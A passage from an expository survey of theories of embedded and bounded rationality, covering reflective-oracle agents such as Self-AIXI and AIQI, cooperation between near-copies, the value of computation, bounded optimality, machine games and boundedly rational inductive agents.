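Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend and correct the earlier work. For games with unknown rules, they separate two versions of the grain of truth condition. The weaker version requires only that a player's beliefs never rule out anything that could happen, while the stronger one requires them to give positive weight to the player's true environment, which consists of the game and the other players. They show that agents using Thompson sampling meet the stronger version and can start out unaware that there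 are any other players. They also extend the construction beyond pairs of actions, so that players can have different sets of actions and observations.

Leike and colleagues had written, without a proof, that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to reflective agents that know the rules of a repeated game and know that the other players are also Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof by constructing the class of strategies the theorem needs, and they show that a player doesn't have to know how the others reason. The players approach a Nash equilibrium without any added exploration.

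Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class of strategies can meet a certain list of conditions in games like Matching Pennies. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one plays with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, consults the oracle about the tth program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so in some round it takes an action that this strategy never would.

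Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility result in 2001. If a small random amount changes each payoff in Matching Pennies, the players will almost never find heads and tails exactly equal in value, so they will not randomise, and a player who learns to predict the other will exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions are exactly tied. This is a valid reply, but the result then depends heavily on the oracle, because players who formed their beliefs in any other way would have no reason to value the two actions exactly equally.

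### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI predicts its environment and plans its own actions by searching through the possibilities. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that also predicts its own future actions. It assumes that it will later act as its model of itself predicts, and takes the available action with the highest expected reward. For 20 successive choices between two actions, a planner might have to consider about a million sequences, but Self-AIXI compares only the next two actions.

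Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches the optimum, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the proof. One was an assumption that the agent's own policy is among those its self-model considers. This is a grain of truth condition, and Catt and colleagues had no example of a policy class that meets it. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle meets this condition.

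The other gap was an assumption that the agent's estimates are reasonable even for situations its own policy doesn't lead to. No one had shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies this assumption. To see why the assumption matters, suppose that every day an agent can pay 20 cents to open a box, and can then take or leave the dollar inside. If the agent believes there is a 10% chance that it would take the dollar, it values opening the box at 10 − 20 = −10 cents. It therefore never opens the box and never discovers that it would take the dollar every time.

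*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repairs the proof by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. In the example, the agent would occasionally open the box by chance, take the dollar and improve its model of itself. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's expected reward eventually stays within some margin of the best still available, and the margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. Their proof still needs the grain of truth condition, but not the assumption about situations the agent doesn't reach.

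Kim and Lee mainly study another agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly, without a separate model of the environment. Its rewards depend on its policy, which depends on its predictions, so it also needs a grain of truth. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and we want AIQI to end up within 0.1 of the optimum. The proof then requires AIQI to act at random with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

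As with Thompson sampling, an agent still counts as optimal even if its exploration leads it into a permanent trap. An agent that never stops acting at random will eventually take any fatal action that remains available.

### Meeting a near-copy

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe instead have beliefs about whole universes, which include both, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what another agent will do.

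In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. The standard argument for defecting is that the agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy's, and defecting pays more whatever the copy does. It pays $4 instead of $3 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the copy defects. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues reason causally, so two of them would both defect and get $1 each, even if they had identical code.

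An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects the copy to do whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth $3 and defecting $1, so it cooperates. Philosophers call this approach evidential decision theory. It also applies to near-copies. If the agent thinks that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability s, the two options are worth:

- cooperate: 3 × s
- defect: 1 × s + 4 × (1 − s) = 4 − 3s

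Cooperating is better if the similarity s is above ⅔. At 90% similarity, cooperating is worth $2.70 and defecting is worth $1.30. At 60%, cooperating is worth $1.80 and defecting is worth $2.20, so the agent defects.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents often have good reason to expect others to resemble them, for example because they are instances of the same AI model or have found the same solution to a similar task. They also show that a preference for simple hypotheses favours this expectation. If describing one agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated ones takes about 2,000, but describing a program and its copy takes only slightly more than 1,000. An agent with a simplicity-weighted prior therefore initially expects others to resemble it more than chance would suggest, though its observations can overturn this.

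Meulemans and colleagues describe universal agents that use reflective oracles to meet the grain of truth condition, so the agents can predict one another consistently. They prove that agents which meet this condition approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'.

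This doesn't guarantee cooperation, even between copies. If both always defect, each can learn to predict that the other will defect. But neither observes what would have happened if it had cooperated, so its beliefs about that can remain wrong. Decision theorists have also long disagreed about whether evidence of this kind should count in a decision at all, and a theorem about equilibria can't settle that.

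### Learning part of a pattern

Joint AIXI had problems because Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a simple rule that applies to only some of the bits. Normalising is known to fix this for deterministic rules, but not for rules that involve chance.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a reflective version of Solomonoff induction learns both kinds of rule. This predictor mixes all the probability distributions that programs with a reflective oracle can generate. The rule may cover only some of the bits, and any process may produce the others. If the rule gives only a range for the probability that the next bit is 1, such as 60% to 80%, the predictor's forecasts approach that range.

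The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so this hypothesis is in the mix with positive weight. As with any hypothesis in the mix, the predictor's total loss can exceed this one's by at most a fixed amount. Since the two differ only on the bits the rule covers, the predictor can't keep making large errors on those bits. The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction because no program can compute its forecasts, so the comparison hypothesis may not be in its mix.

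Kusum also bounds the errors. Let d be the distance between a forecast and the range that the rule allows, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule. The expected total of d² over all forecasts is at most

(K + C) × 0.35

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C were 100, the total would be at most about 35, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 would be at most about 3,500. The theorem doesn't give a value for C.

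The bits that follow the rule can represent an environment's responses, and the other bits an agent's actions. A reflective predictor therefore learns a computable environment no matter what process chooses the actions, even if the environment involves chance. Kusum's result does not settle whether ordinary Solomonoff induction does the same.

### What the oracle gives away

A reflective oracle lets agents predict others as powerful as themselves, but it also removes their uncertainty about long computations. Let M be a program that does the year of squarings behind the $100 ticket and outputs 1 if the result is odd. M always stops and uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. An agent with a reflective oracle submits M with p = ½ and immediately learns which. Likewise, it has no logical uncertainty about the output of any other deterministic program that stops.

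The oracle's answers are less informative about programs that don't stop. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and output 1 only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, and the oracle may give any answer about it. Leike and colleagues prove that, therefore, no program can use a reflective oracle to decide reliably which programs stop. An agent with a deadline, however, mostly needs to know about computations that stop but take too long to run.

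Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one, is that it assumes unlimited computation. They note that it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. For example, a faster processor would be of little use to an agent that already has unlimited access to the oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues raise a second concern, that the players must all use the same reflective oracle. They find this hard to justify for people, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. If one of the two drivers on the narrow road uses an oracle that favours the left and the other uses one that favours the right, they will crash, even though each oracle can be consistent by itself.

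Approximating the oracle doesn't produce a useful probability for the ticket either. The method of Leike and colleagues rejects an answer about M only if the part of the run it has simulated contradicts that answer. Until it has simulated the whole year of squarings, "yes", "no" and every random mixture of the two pass this test, so the answer it reports depends on the order in which it tries them. If a logical inductor faced an endless series of such tickets, and no fast program could find a pattern in the results, it would eventually give "odd" a probability close to the proportion of odd results. Nothing in the method of Leike and colleagues moves its answers towards that proportion.

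## How is the cost of thinking built into models of rational choice?

Agents with a reflective oracle are modeled as thinking without using any resources. Other theories, most of them from economics and computer science, describe agents whose thinking uses up time, memory or money. These theories differ in what they limit and in who must find the best way to work within the limit.

| Model | What it limits or charges for | Who looks for the best, and among what |
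|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | time spent looking | nobody; the agent stops at the first option that is good enough |
| Type II rationality | each step of deliberation | the agent, among ways of deliberating |
| Bounded optimality | the machine's speed and memory | a designer, among programs |
| Machine games | running a program | each player, among programs, at no charge |
| Finite automata | the number of internal states | a designer or player, among small machines |
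| Information cost | departing from a default | the agent, among probabilities for its actions |

### Good enough, or best after costs

The economist Herbert Simon objected that real buyers, sellers and firms have too little time and reasoning power to maximise expected utility. He studied satisficing, in which an agent sets an "aspiration level" in advance and considers options until one reaches it.

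Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and examining one costs $2. The best aspiration level is $80. If the agent already has an option worth $80, the next one has a 1 in 5 chance of being better, by $10 on average, so the expected gain from examining it is $2, the same as the cost. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that theorists could calculate the best level for some problems like this one. But those calculations kept the agent's basic design fixed and did not lead to a general theory of how a limited agent should think.

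In 1971, I. J. Good proposed a more general standard, type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." He called ordinary expected-utility maximisation type I rationality. Russell and Subramanian interpret a type II agent as one that picks the best combination of a line of thought and the action it leads to. In a chess game with a time limit for each move, such an agent would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it could find in time.

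### The value of one more computation

An agent could try to meet Good's standard one computation at a time. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to James Matheson and to Good, who both suggested it in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory from the late 1980s. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) states their definition, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. If the agent will act straight afterwards, this is:

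value = E[highest expected utility after the computation] − highest expected utility now − cost

Suppose the program choosing between $40 and the $100 ticket can run a quick test for $3. The test reports "odd" half the time and "even" half the time, and each report is right 70% of the time. (Nobody knows of such a test for repeated squaring, so this ticket depends on an easier computation.) The program would take the ticket after "odd" and the cash after "even", for an average of $55 before paying for the test. Without the test, it would take the ticket for an average of $50, so the value of the test is 55 − 50 − 3 = $2.

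A single test that is right only 60% of the time is useless even if it's free. But suppose the program can run two such tests for $1 each, and their errors are independent. It can take the ticket if the first report is "odd", and otherwise run the second test. If the second report is "odd", the two reports cancel out and the ticket is worth $50 again. If it is "even", the ticket is worth about $31 and the program takes the cash. After costs, this plan earns $50.90 on average, 90 cents more than taking the ticket immediately. If the program looked only one computation ahead, it would never run the first test.

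Hay and colleagues prove that this short-sighted rule never continues when the best policy would stop, though it often stops too early. They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of knowing the answer for certain, divided by the cost of each computation. Certainty about the ticket is worth $20, so at $1 a test the average can't exceed 20 tests. On a particular occasion the agent may run many more, and may even spend more than the decision is worth, because the reports can keep cancelling out.

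The value of a computation also depends on which other options the agent has. In one example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and each option's two values are equally likely. Checking the value of either option subtracts 0.2 from the result, which the figures below leave out. If a third option is certainly worth 0, checking the first raises the expected result from 1 to 1.25, while checking only the second can't change the choice. If the third option is certainly worth 1, checking the second raises the expected result to 1.375, and checking the first still raises it only to 1.25. An agent therefore can't find the best computation by giving each one a fixed score that ignores the other options.

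Even rough estimates can save a lot of work. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990), a program for the board game Othello evaluates another position only if the expected benefit outweighs the computation required. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves ahead, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show much about which program was stronger, but the sixty-fold difference in positions examined is too large to attribute to luck.

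### The regress

Russell concedes that his formula is hard to evaluate during play, so the program relied on approximations and on tables he had prepared beforehand. Any agent that estimates the value of its computations has this difficulty, because the estimate itself requires computation. If the program used $3 worth of time to work out that the test was worth $2, it would have done better to skip the calculation. Finding that out in advance would take another calculation, which might also take more time than it was worth.

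Thorstad (2022) treats this regress as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality. Horvitz and Breese study its practical side in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990). An agent has to divide its time between working on a problem and metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason. Calculating the exact value of a computation is usually infeasible, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021).

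An agent can end the regress as the Othello program did, by following a rule that takes little computation without checking whether the rule is worth following, though somebody still has to choose the rule.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian evaluate whole programs. They write V(l, M, E) for the average utility that program l obtains when it runs on machine M in a class of environments E, with each environment weighted by its probability.

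**Bounded optimality:** a program is bounded-optimal for M and E if no other program that M can run has a higher V(l, M, E).

Bounded optimality accounts for the time spent thinking at every level, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would score badly because it would run out of time and lose every game. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a bounded-optimal program always exists. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as every other.

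Their main example is a machine with a few decision rules, each of which takes a certain time and recommends an action of a certain average quality. When a deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. If it knows the deadline, it should run the best rule that can finish in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by c, it should run the rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

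When the deadline is unknown, it can be worth running several rules in sequence. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that. Its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other sequence does better, though the 5-second rule alone does equally well. If the 2-second rule had a quality of 0.3, running it before the 5-second rule would raise the expected quality to 0.30.

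Russell and Subramanian tried this in a simulated mail-sorting machine, which had to read each address before the next letter arrived. When the letters arrived at the best speed, an optimal sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

### A program for every deadline

Finding the exact optimum is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard that ignores constant factors in speed. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest utility that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be M running k times as fast.

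**Asymptotic bounded optimality:** program l meets this standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

In other words, the program can match any rival in the hardest cases if it runs on a faster machine. Their main theorem is that a single program can meet this standard for a whole family of deadlines and time costs. It does so by running the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on.

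This works for any deadline of t seconds because the first power of 2 that is at least t is less than 2t. All the runs up to and including the one of that length take less than twice that long in total, so they take less than 4t seconds. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them before the deadline. With the three rules above, the program runs nothing, then the 2-second rule twice, then the 7-second rule. The faster machine completes all this in 2.75 seconds, by which time the ordinary machine would have finished only the 2-second rule.

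The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops when the signal arrives. If each second of delay reduces utility by a known amount, the theorem requires someone to give the program a suitable aspiration level, as in Simon's theory.

### The designer's problem

A bounded-optimal agent only has to run its program. A designer has to find that program, and the theory doesn't count the work this takes.

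The search is manageable for the simple machine. With 40 rules there are about a trillion sequences worth considering, but if the rules take from 1 to 40 seconds, Russell and Subramanian's method needs only about 1.3 million steps, ignoring constant factors. No such method exists for programs in general. Their example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for which the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. AIXItl does this kind of search itself, which is why it is so slow.

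A human designer is also an embedded agent with limited time, so the theory only moves the regress to the designer, whose thinking time it leaves out. The definition also isn't useful for a single logical fact. If the class of environments contains only the $100 ticket, a bounded-optimal program is one line of code that immediately takes the better option, but the designer can't tell which line that is without knowing whether the output is odd.

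### Games in which running a program costs money

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends game theory to account for the computation players use to choose their actions. Each player chooses a machine that takes the player's private information as input and outputs an action. The player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of the machines, which can mean their running time, memory, length or use of random numbers. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, except that players choose machines instead of strategies.

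In their simplest example, a single player receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000, but the player can also pass and collect $1. Any machine that runs long enough to test the number costs $2. The options compare as follows:

- Testing the number and answering correctly earns 2 − 2 = $0.
- Always answering "not prime" loses about $27 on average, since roughly 1 in 35 of these numbers is prime.
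- Always passing earns $1.

Passing is best. If computation were free, as ordinary game theory assumes, the player would test every number and earn $2. (A real computer can test a number of this size very cheaply, so the $2 charge is only for illustration.)

The result depends on the player choosing a machine before seeing the number. Once the number is known, the best machine is one that prints the right answer without computing it, just as with the ticket. Halpern and Pass also don't count the work of finding the best machine against the player. They consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the game, but an agent facing a new computation lacks that experience.

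Taking the effort of computation into account explains why people pay for some kinds of information. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) describe a secret number from 1 to 1,000 in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the secret, so this information has no value under the standard calculation. But it cuts the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

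### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Halpern and Pass show that a game may have no equilibrium if randomising carries a penalty. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and a player loses 1 point for using a machine that always makes the same move or 2 points for using one that randomises.

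If a player randomises, some single move does at least as well against the opponent's machine, and playing it every time saves 1, so the player should switch. The same is true of the opponent, so neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But if each player always makes one fixed move, at least one of them could do better by changing it, so there is no equilibrium.

A game can lack an equilibrium even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most T times gives each move a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, which is never exactly ⅓. It can get very close by tossing the coin twice, playing rock, paper or scissors on three of the four results, and tossing twice more on the fourth. If both players do this, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) reports that an equilibrium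 always exists if randomising is free and a program can compute all the relevant probabilities.

### Agents with a limited number of states

A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as inputs arrive. Its states are its only memory, so limiting their number limits what it can remember. In 1985, Abraham Neyman used such machines to study the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Players without this limit always defect, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Neyman found that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

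Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model instead lets players use as many states as they like but charges for each one. Halpern and Pass prefer charging for states to limiting them, because Neyman's cooperative strategies need large, complicated automata, which makes them a poor explanation of why people cooperate. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round, mutual defection gives each −3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −5. Suppose both play tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, and each round's payoff is worth 5% less than the last. The most profitable deviation is to defect only in the final round, which gains 2, worth just over 0.01 at the start, but requires the player to count the rounds. If the charge for the memory needed to count is larger than that, both players do best by keeping to tit-for-tat.

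Andrea Wilson applied the idea to a single agent that sees a long series of clues and must then decide which of two states the world is in. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the best automaton she found has states that form a line. It moves left on the strongest kind of clue for one answer, moves right on the strongest kind for the other, and ignores other clues. Once it reaches either end, it rarely moves back.

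Two such automata can see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each has five states in a line, and the first starts one state to the left of the second. Early clues favour left and move the first automaton to the left-hand end, where it stays. The second stops one state short of that end, and when later clues favour right, it moves all the way to the right-hand end. Psychologists have observed similar behaviour in people, and in this model it is the best use of a small memory.

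An agent with little memory can also do well in a changing world. Halpern and colleagues tested automata that choose between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Each round, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that times would change. An agent that always knew whether times were good or bad would earn an average of 0.5 a round. A five-state automaton earned more than 0.4, and a two-state one more than 0.15.

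### Paying to depart from a default

Information-cost models start with a default, which is the probability q(a) that an agent would take each action a if it made no effort. The agent chooses new probabilities p(a) to maximise

the sum of p(a) × U(a) over all actions − (1/κ) × D(p, q)

where U(a) is the utility of action a, κ measures how much effort the agent makes, and D(p, q) is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)), a standard measure of how far p is from q. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the solution, which is an exponential choice rule:

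p(a) is proportional to q(a) × exp(κ × U(a))

Suppose an agent takes the cash 90% of the time by default, and the ticket is worth $10 more than the cash. With κ = 0.2, the rule multiplies the odds on the ticket by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 10% to 45%. With κ = 0.5, the probability is 94%. With κ near 0, the agent still takes the cash about 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues use the rule to model people who review an AI system's suggestions. They assume that the more a suggestion changes, the further the default leans towards rejection, so a programmer might accept a small fix but reject a better but much larger rewrite.

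The penalty in this model is for departing from the default, and it has no direct connection with computation steps. The penalty for moving from 10% to 45% is the same whether the agent could work out the ticket's value in a second or only in a year. If the default is already the best action, the penalty is zero, however long it would take to discover that. The formula also uses the utilities U(a) as if the agent knew them, but the whole difficulty with the ticket program is working out the utility.

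### Are unfinished computations just random draws?

One complaint about models of costly thinking is that they treat unfinished computations like coin tosses and so ignore the logical relations between them.

The complaint applies to some of the worked examples. Russell's Othello program treats the values of unexamined positions as independent draws from a known distribution, although he notes that it could adjust the distribution as results come in. Several of Hay and colleagues' examples also treat simulations as independent once the success rate is known. An agent that went further and treated all its computations as independent could waste money. Suppose one ticket pays if a program's output is odd, and another pays if the output plus 1 is odd. The agent might pay for two long computations, although the first would show which ticket pays.

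But the general definition in *Selecting Computations* doesn't require independence. It allows any joint probability distribution over the results, including one that assigns zero probability to both tickets paying. An agent with that distribution would see that the second computation was worthless. The definition takes the distribution as given, however, so it accounts for only the logical relations that someone has already built into the distribution.

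Halpern and colleagues are more permissive. Their agent can assign positive probability to states in which a composite number is prime, which they consider necessary for describing mistaken beliefs. Their model allows an agent to believe both that 91 is prime and that 91 = 7 × 13.

The complaint doesn't apply to the definition of bounded optimality. A designer scores each program by what happens when it runs, so any logical relation that a program exploits improves its score. Russell and Subramanian's worked model is less general because its rules can't use one another's results, and they leave rules that can for later work. The complaint also doesn't apply to Wilson's automata, because their uncertainty is about the world and not about mathematics.

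An agent may be unable to work out the probabilities it needs even if it knows exactly how the evidence arises. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that has the complete code of a randomised program, sees one of its outputs and must use that output to choose the best action. If one action is best whatever the state of the world, the agent can take it and ignore the output. Otherwise, no polynomial-time method always makes the best choice, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, which would imply that P equals NP. This holds even if the program has only two possible outputs. If P and NP differ, no deterministic polynomial-time method can even guarantee a better approximation to the best choice after every output than the agent could get by ignoring the output.

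## How can an agent choose when it cannot compute what its options are worth?

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the obvious way to choose using a logical inductor fails, for reasons that Scott Garrabrant described in 2017. In this plan, the agent uses the inductor's probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option, then takes the option with the highest.

### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

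In Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent uses a logical inductor every day to estimate how much it will receive if it takes each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, this agent takes the $5 every day forever.

The cause is conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out to be false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets heavily that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. These bets push the market's estimate for the $10 close to zero, so the agent takes the $5. That voids the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can make them again the next day. Better-informed traders have too little money to move the price, and they can't win any from this trader because bets about taking the $10 are always voided.

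Forced exploration would correct the estimate, but it can lead the agent to learn a bad policy if something in the environment predicts the agent. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. The market sets this probability without knowing whether the agent is about to explore, so on any given day taking the $10 brings in $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10. If it explores 1% of the time, it earns about $11 a day, but it would earn about $104 if it took the $5 whenever it wasn't exploring.

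Garrabrant's second obstacle resembles counterfactual mugging. Each day the agent learns a secret bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A powerful predictor, which doesn't know the bit, predicts what the agent does when the bit is 0. If the prediction is that it takes the $5, the agent gets an extra $100 on days when the bit is 1. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 would therefore earn $57.50 a day on average. But taking the $5 brings no bonus on the day the agent takes it, so the agent always takes the $10 and earns $10 a day.

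*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took an action must match its beliefs about what to expect given that it does take it, because otherwise a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the agent. The post concedes that agents whose beliefs match in this way still do silly things in some problems.

### Recommendations and promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory doesn't require an agent to have beliefs about the options it doesn't take. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that this question has an answer. The agent also estimates its reward in each round.

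The agent chooses using a list of hypotheses, which might include every program that runs within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward for taking it. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld compares the hypotheses to ten people in a room advising someone who knows nothing about chess. One might recommend a knight move and promise a 60% chance of winning.

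A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions.

**No overestimation** means that the agent's estimate minus its reward, averaged over all rounds so far, eventually stays at or below any given positive margin.

**Coverage:** for every hypothesis on the list, one of these is true:

- the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds;
- the agent keeps testing the hypothesis, and its record falls without limit over the rounds in which it promises more.

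A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The record is the reward minus the promise, summed over all tests so far.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. To meet both conditions, an agent must make estimates as high as the best reliable promises and then earn the rewards it estimates.

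Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can go wrong if it ignores promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned most when tested, because the tests may be unrepresentative. Suppose the options are sums of money, 0.2 or 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 or 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger sum. The other does so in odd rounds but recommends the smaller sum in even rounds. If the agent tests the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Promises remove this bias. In even rounds, the first hypothesis can promise 0.9 and keep its promise whenever the agent tests it, while the second can't keep a promise of more than 0.6.

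### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction each round. Each hypothesis has a balance of virtual money, which starts at 0. It bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets.

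Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis on the list in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, but each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit.

Suppose two hypotheses compete in a repeated version of the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ always pays ½, and a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. Hypothesis S recommends a₀ and promises 0.50, while hypothesis G recommends a₁ and promises 1. For simplicity, both get an allowance of 1/n in round n. The table starts in round 10, when G has 0.85 and S has enough to bid the full 0.50 it promises.

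| Round | G's balance and bid | S's bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.50 | a₁ | 0 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.50 | a₀ | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.50 | a₀ | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.50 | a₀ | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.55 | 0.50 | a₁ | 0 |
| 18 | 0.06 | 0.50 | a₀ | 0.50 |

G loses its whole balance whenever it wins, and has to save up its allowance before it can win again. This takes longer each time because the allowance keeps shrinking. G next wins in rounds 28 and 46, then only about 20 more times in the first million rounds.

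The auction prevents lasting overestimation because the agent overestimates only when the winning hypothesis loses money. No balance can fall below 0, so the hypotheses together can't lose more than their allowances and winnings. With an allowance of 1/(n × i²), all the allowances in the first million rounds add up to about 24. The average overestimation over those rounds is therefore at most 0.000024.

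The auction also covers every hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. In those rounds its balance must be smaller than its promise, because otherwise it would have bid the full promise and the estimate would have been at least that high. So its balance keeps dropping below 1. Since its allowance adds up without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, which are its tests.

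### A digit of π or a fixed sum

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed sum or a bet that pays the value of the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1. Assume the digits are pseudorandom, so the agent can't predict them better than chance in the time it has.

One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0 because the option always pays what was promised. The coverage condition then requires the agent's estimate to be at least the fixed sum in all but finitely many rounds.

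Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent kept testing this hypothesis, the average reward would be ½, and the hypothesis's record would rise by about 0.01 per test. So the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. The same reasoning applies to any promise below ½, such as 0.499.

If the fixed sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent's estimates must eventually average at least (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking the digit in nearly every round when the sum is 0.3 and the sum in nearly every round when it is 0.6. Likewise, if a BRIA faced an endless series of choices between $40 and a new $100 ticket, and half the tickets won in no predictable order, it would learn to take the ticket almost every time.

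The Adversarial Offer has the same result for every BRIA, whether or not it uses an auction. Hypothesis S's promise is always met, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least ½. If the agent took a₁ in 10% of rounds, it would average only 0.45 and keep overestimating, which a BRIA can't do. The share of rounds in which it takes a₁ therefore has to shrink to 0. A BRIA avoids the contradiction that a logically omniscient agent faces here because it never has to value an option it doesn't take.

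### Guaranteed, random and pseudorandom payoffs

Oesterheld and colleagues generalise these examples in two theorems about a BRIA that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit:

- **Guaranteed payoffs:** suppose a fast program can pick out an option in each round and calculate an amount that this option is certain to pay if the agent takes it. In the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those amounts.
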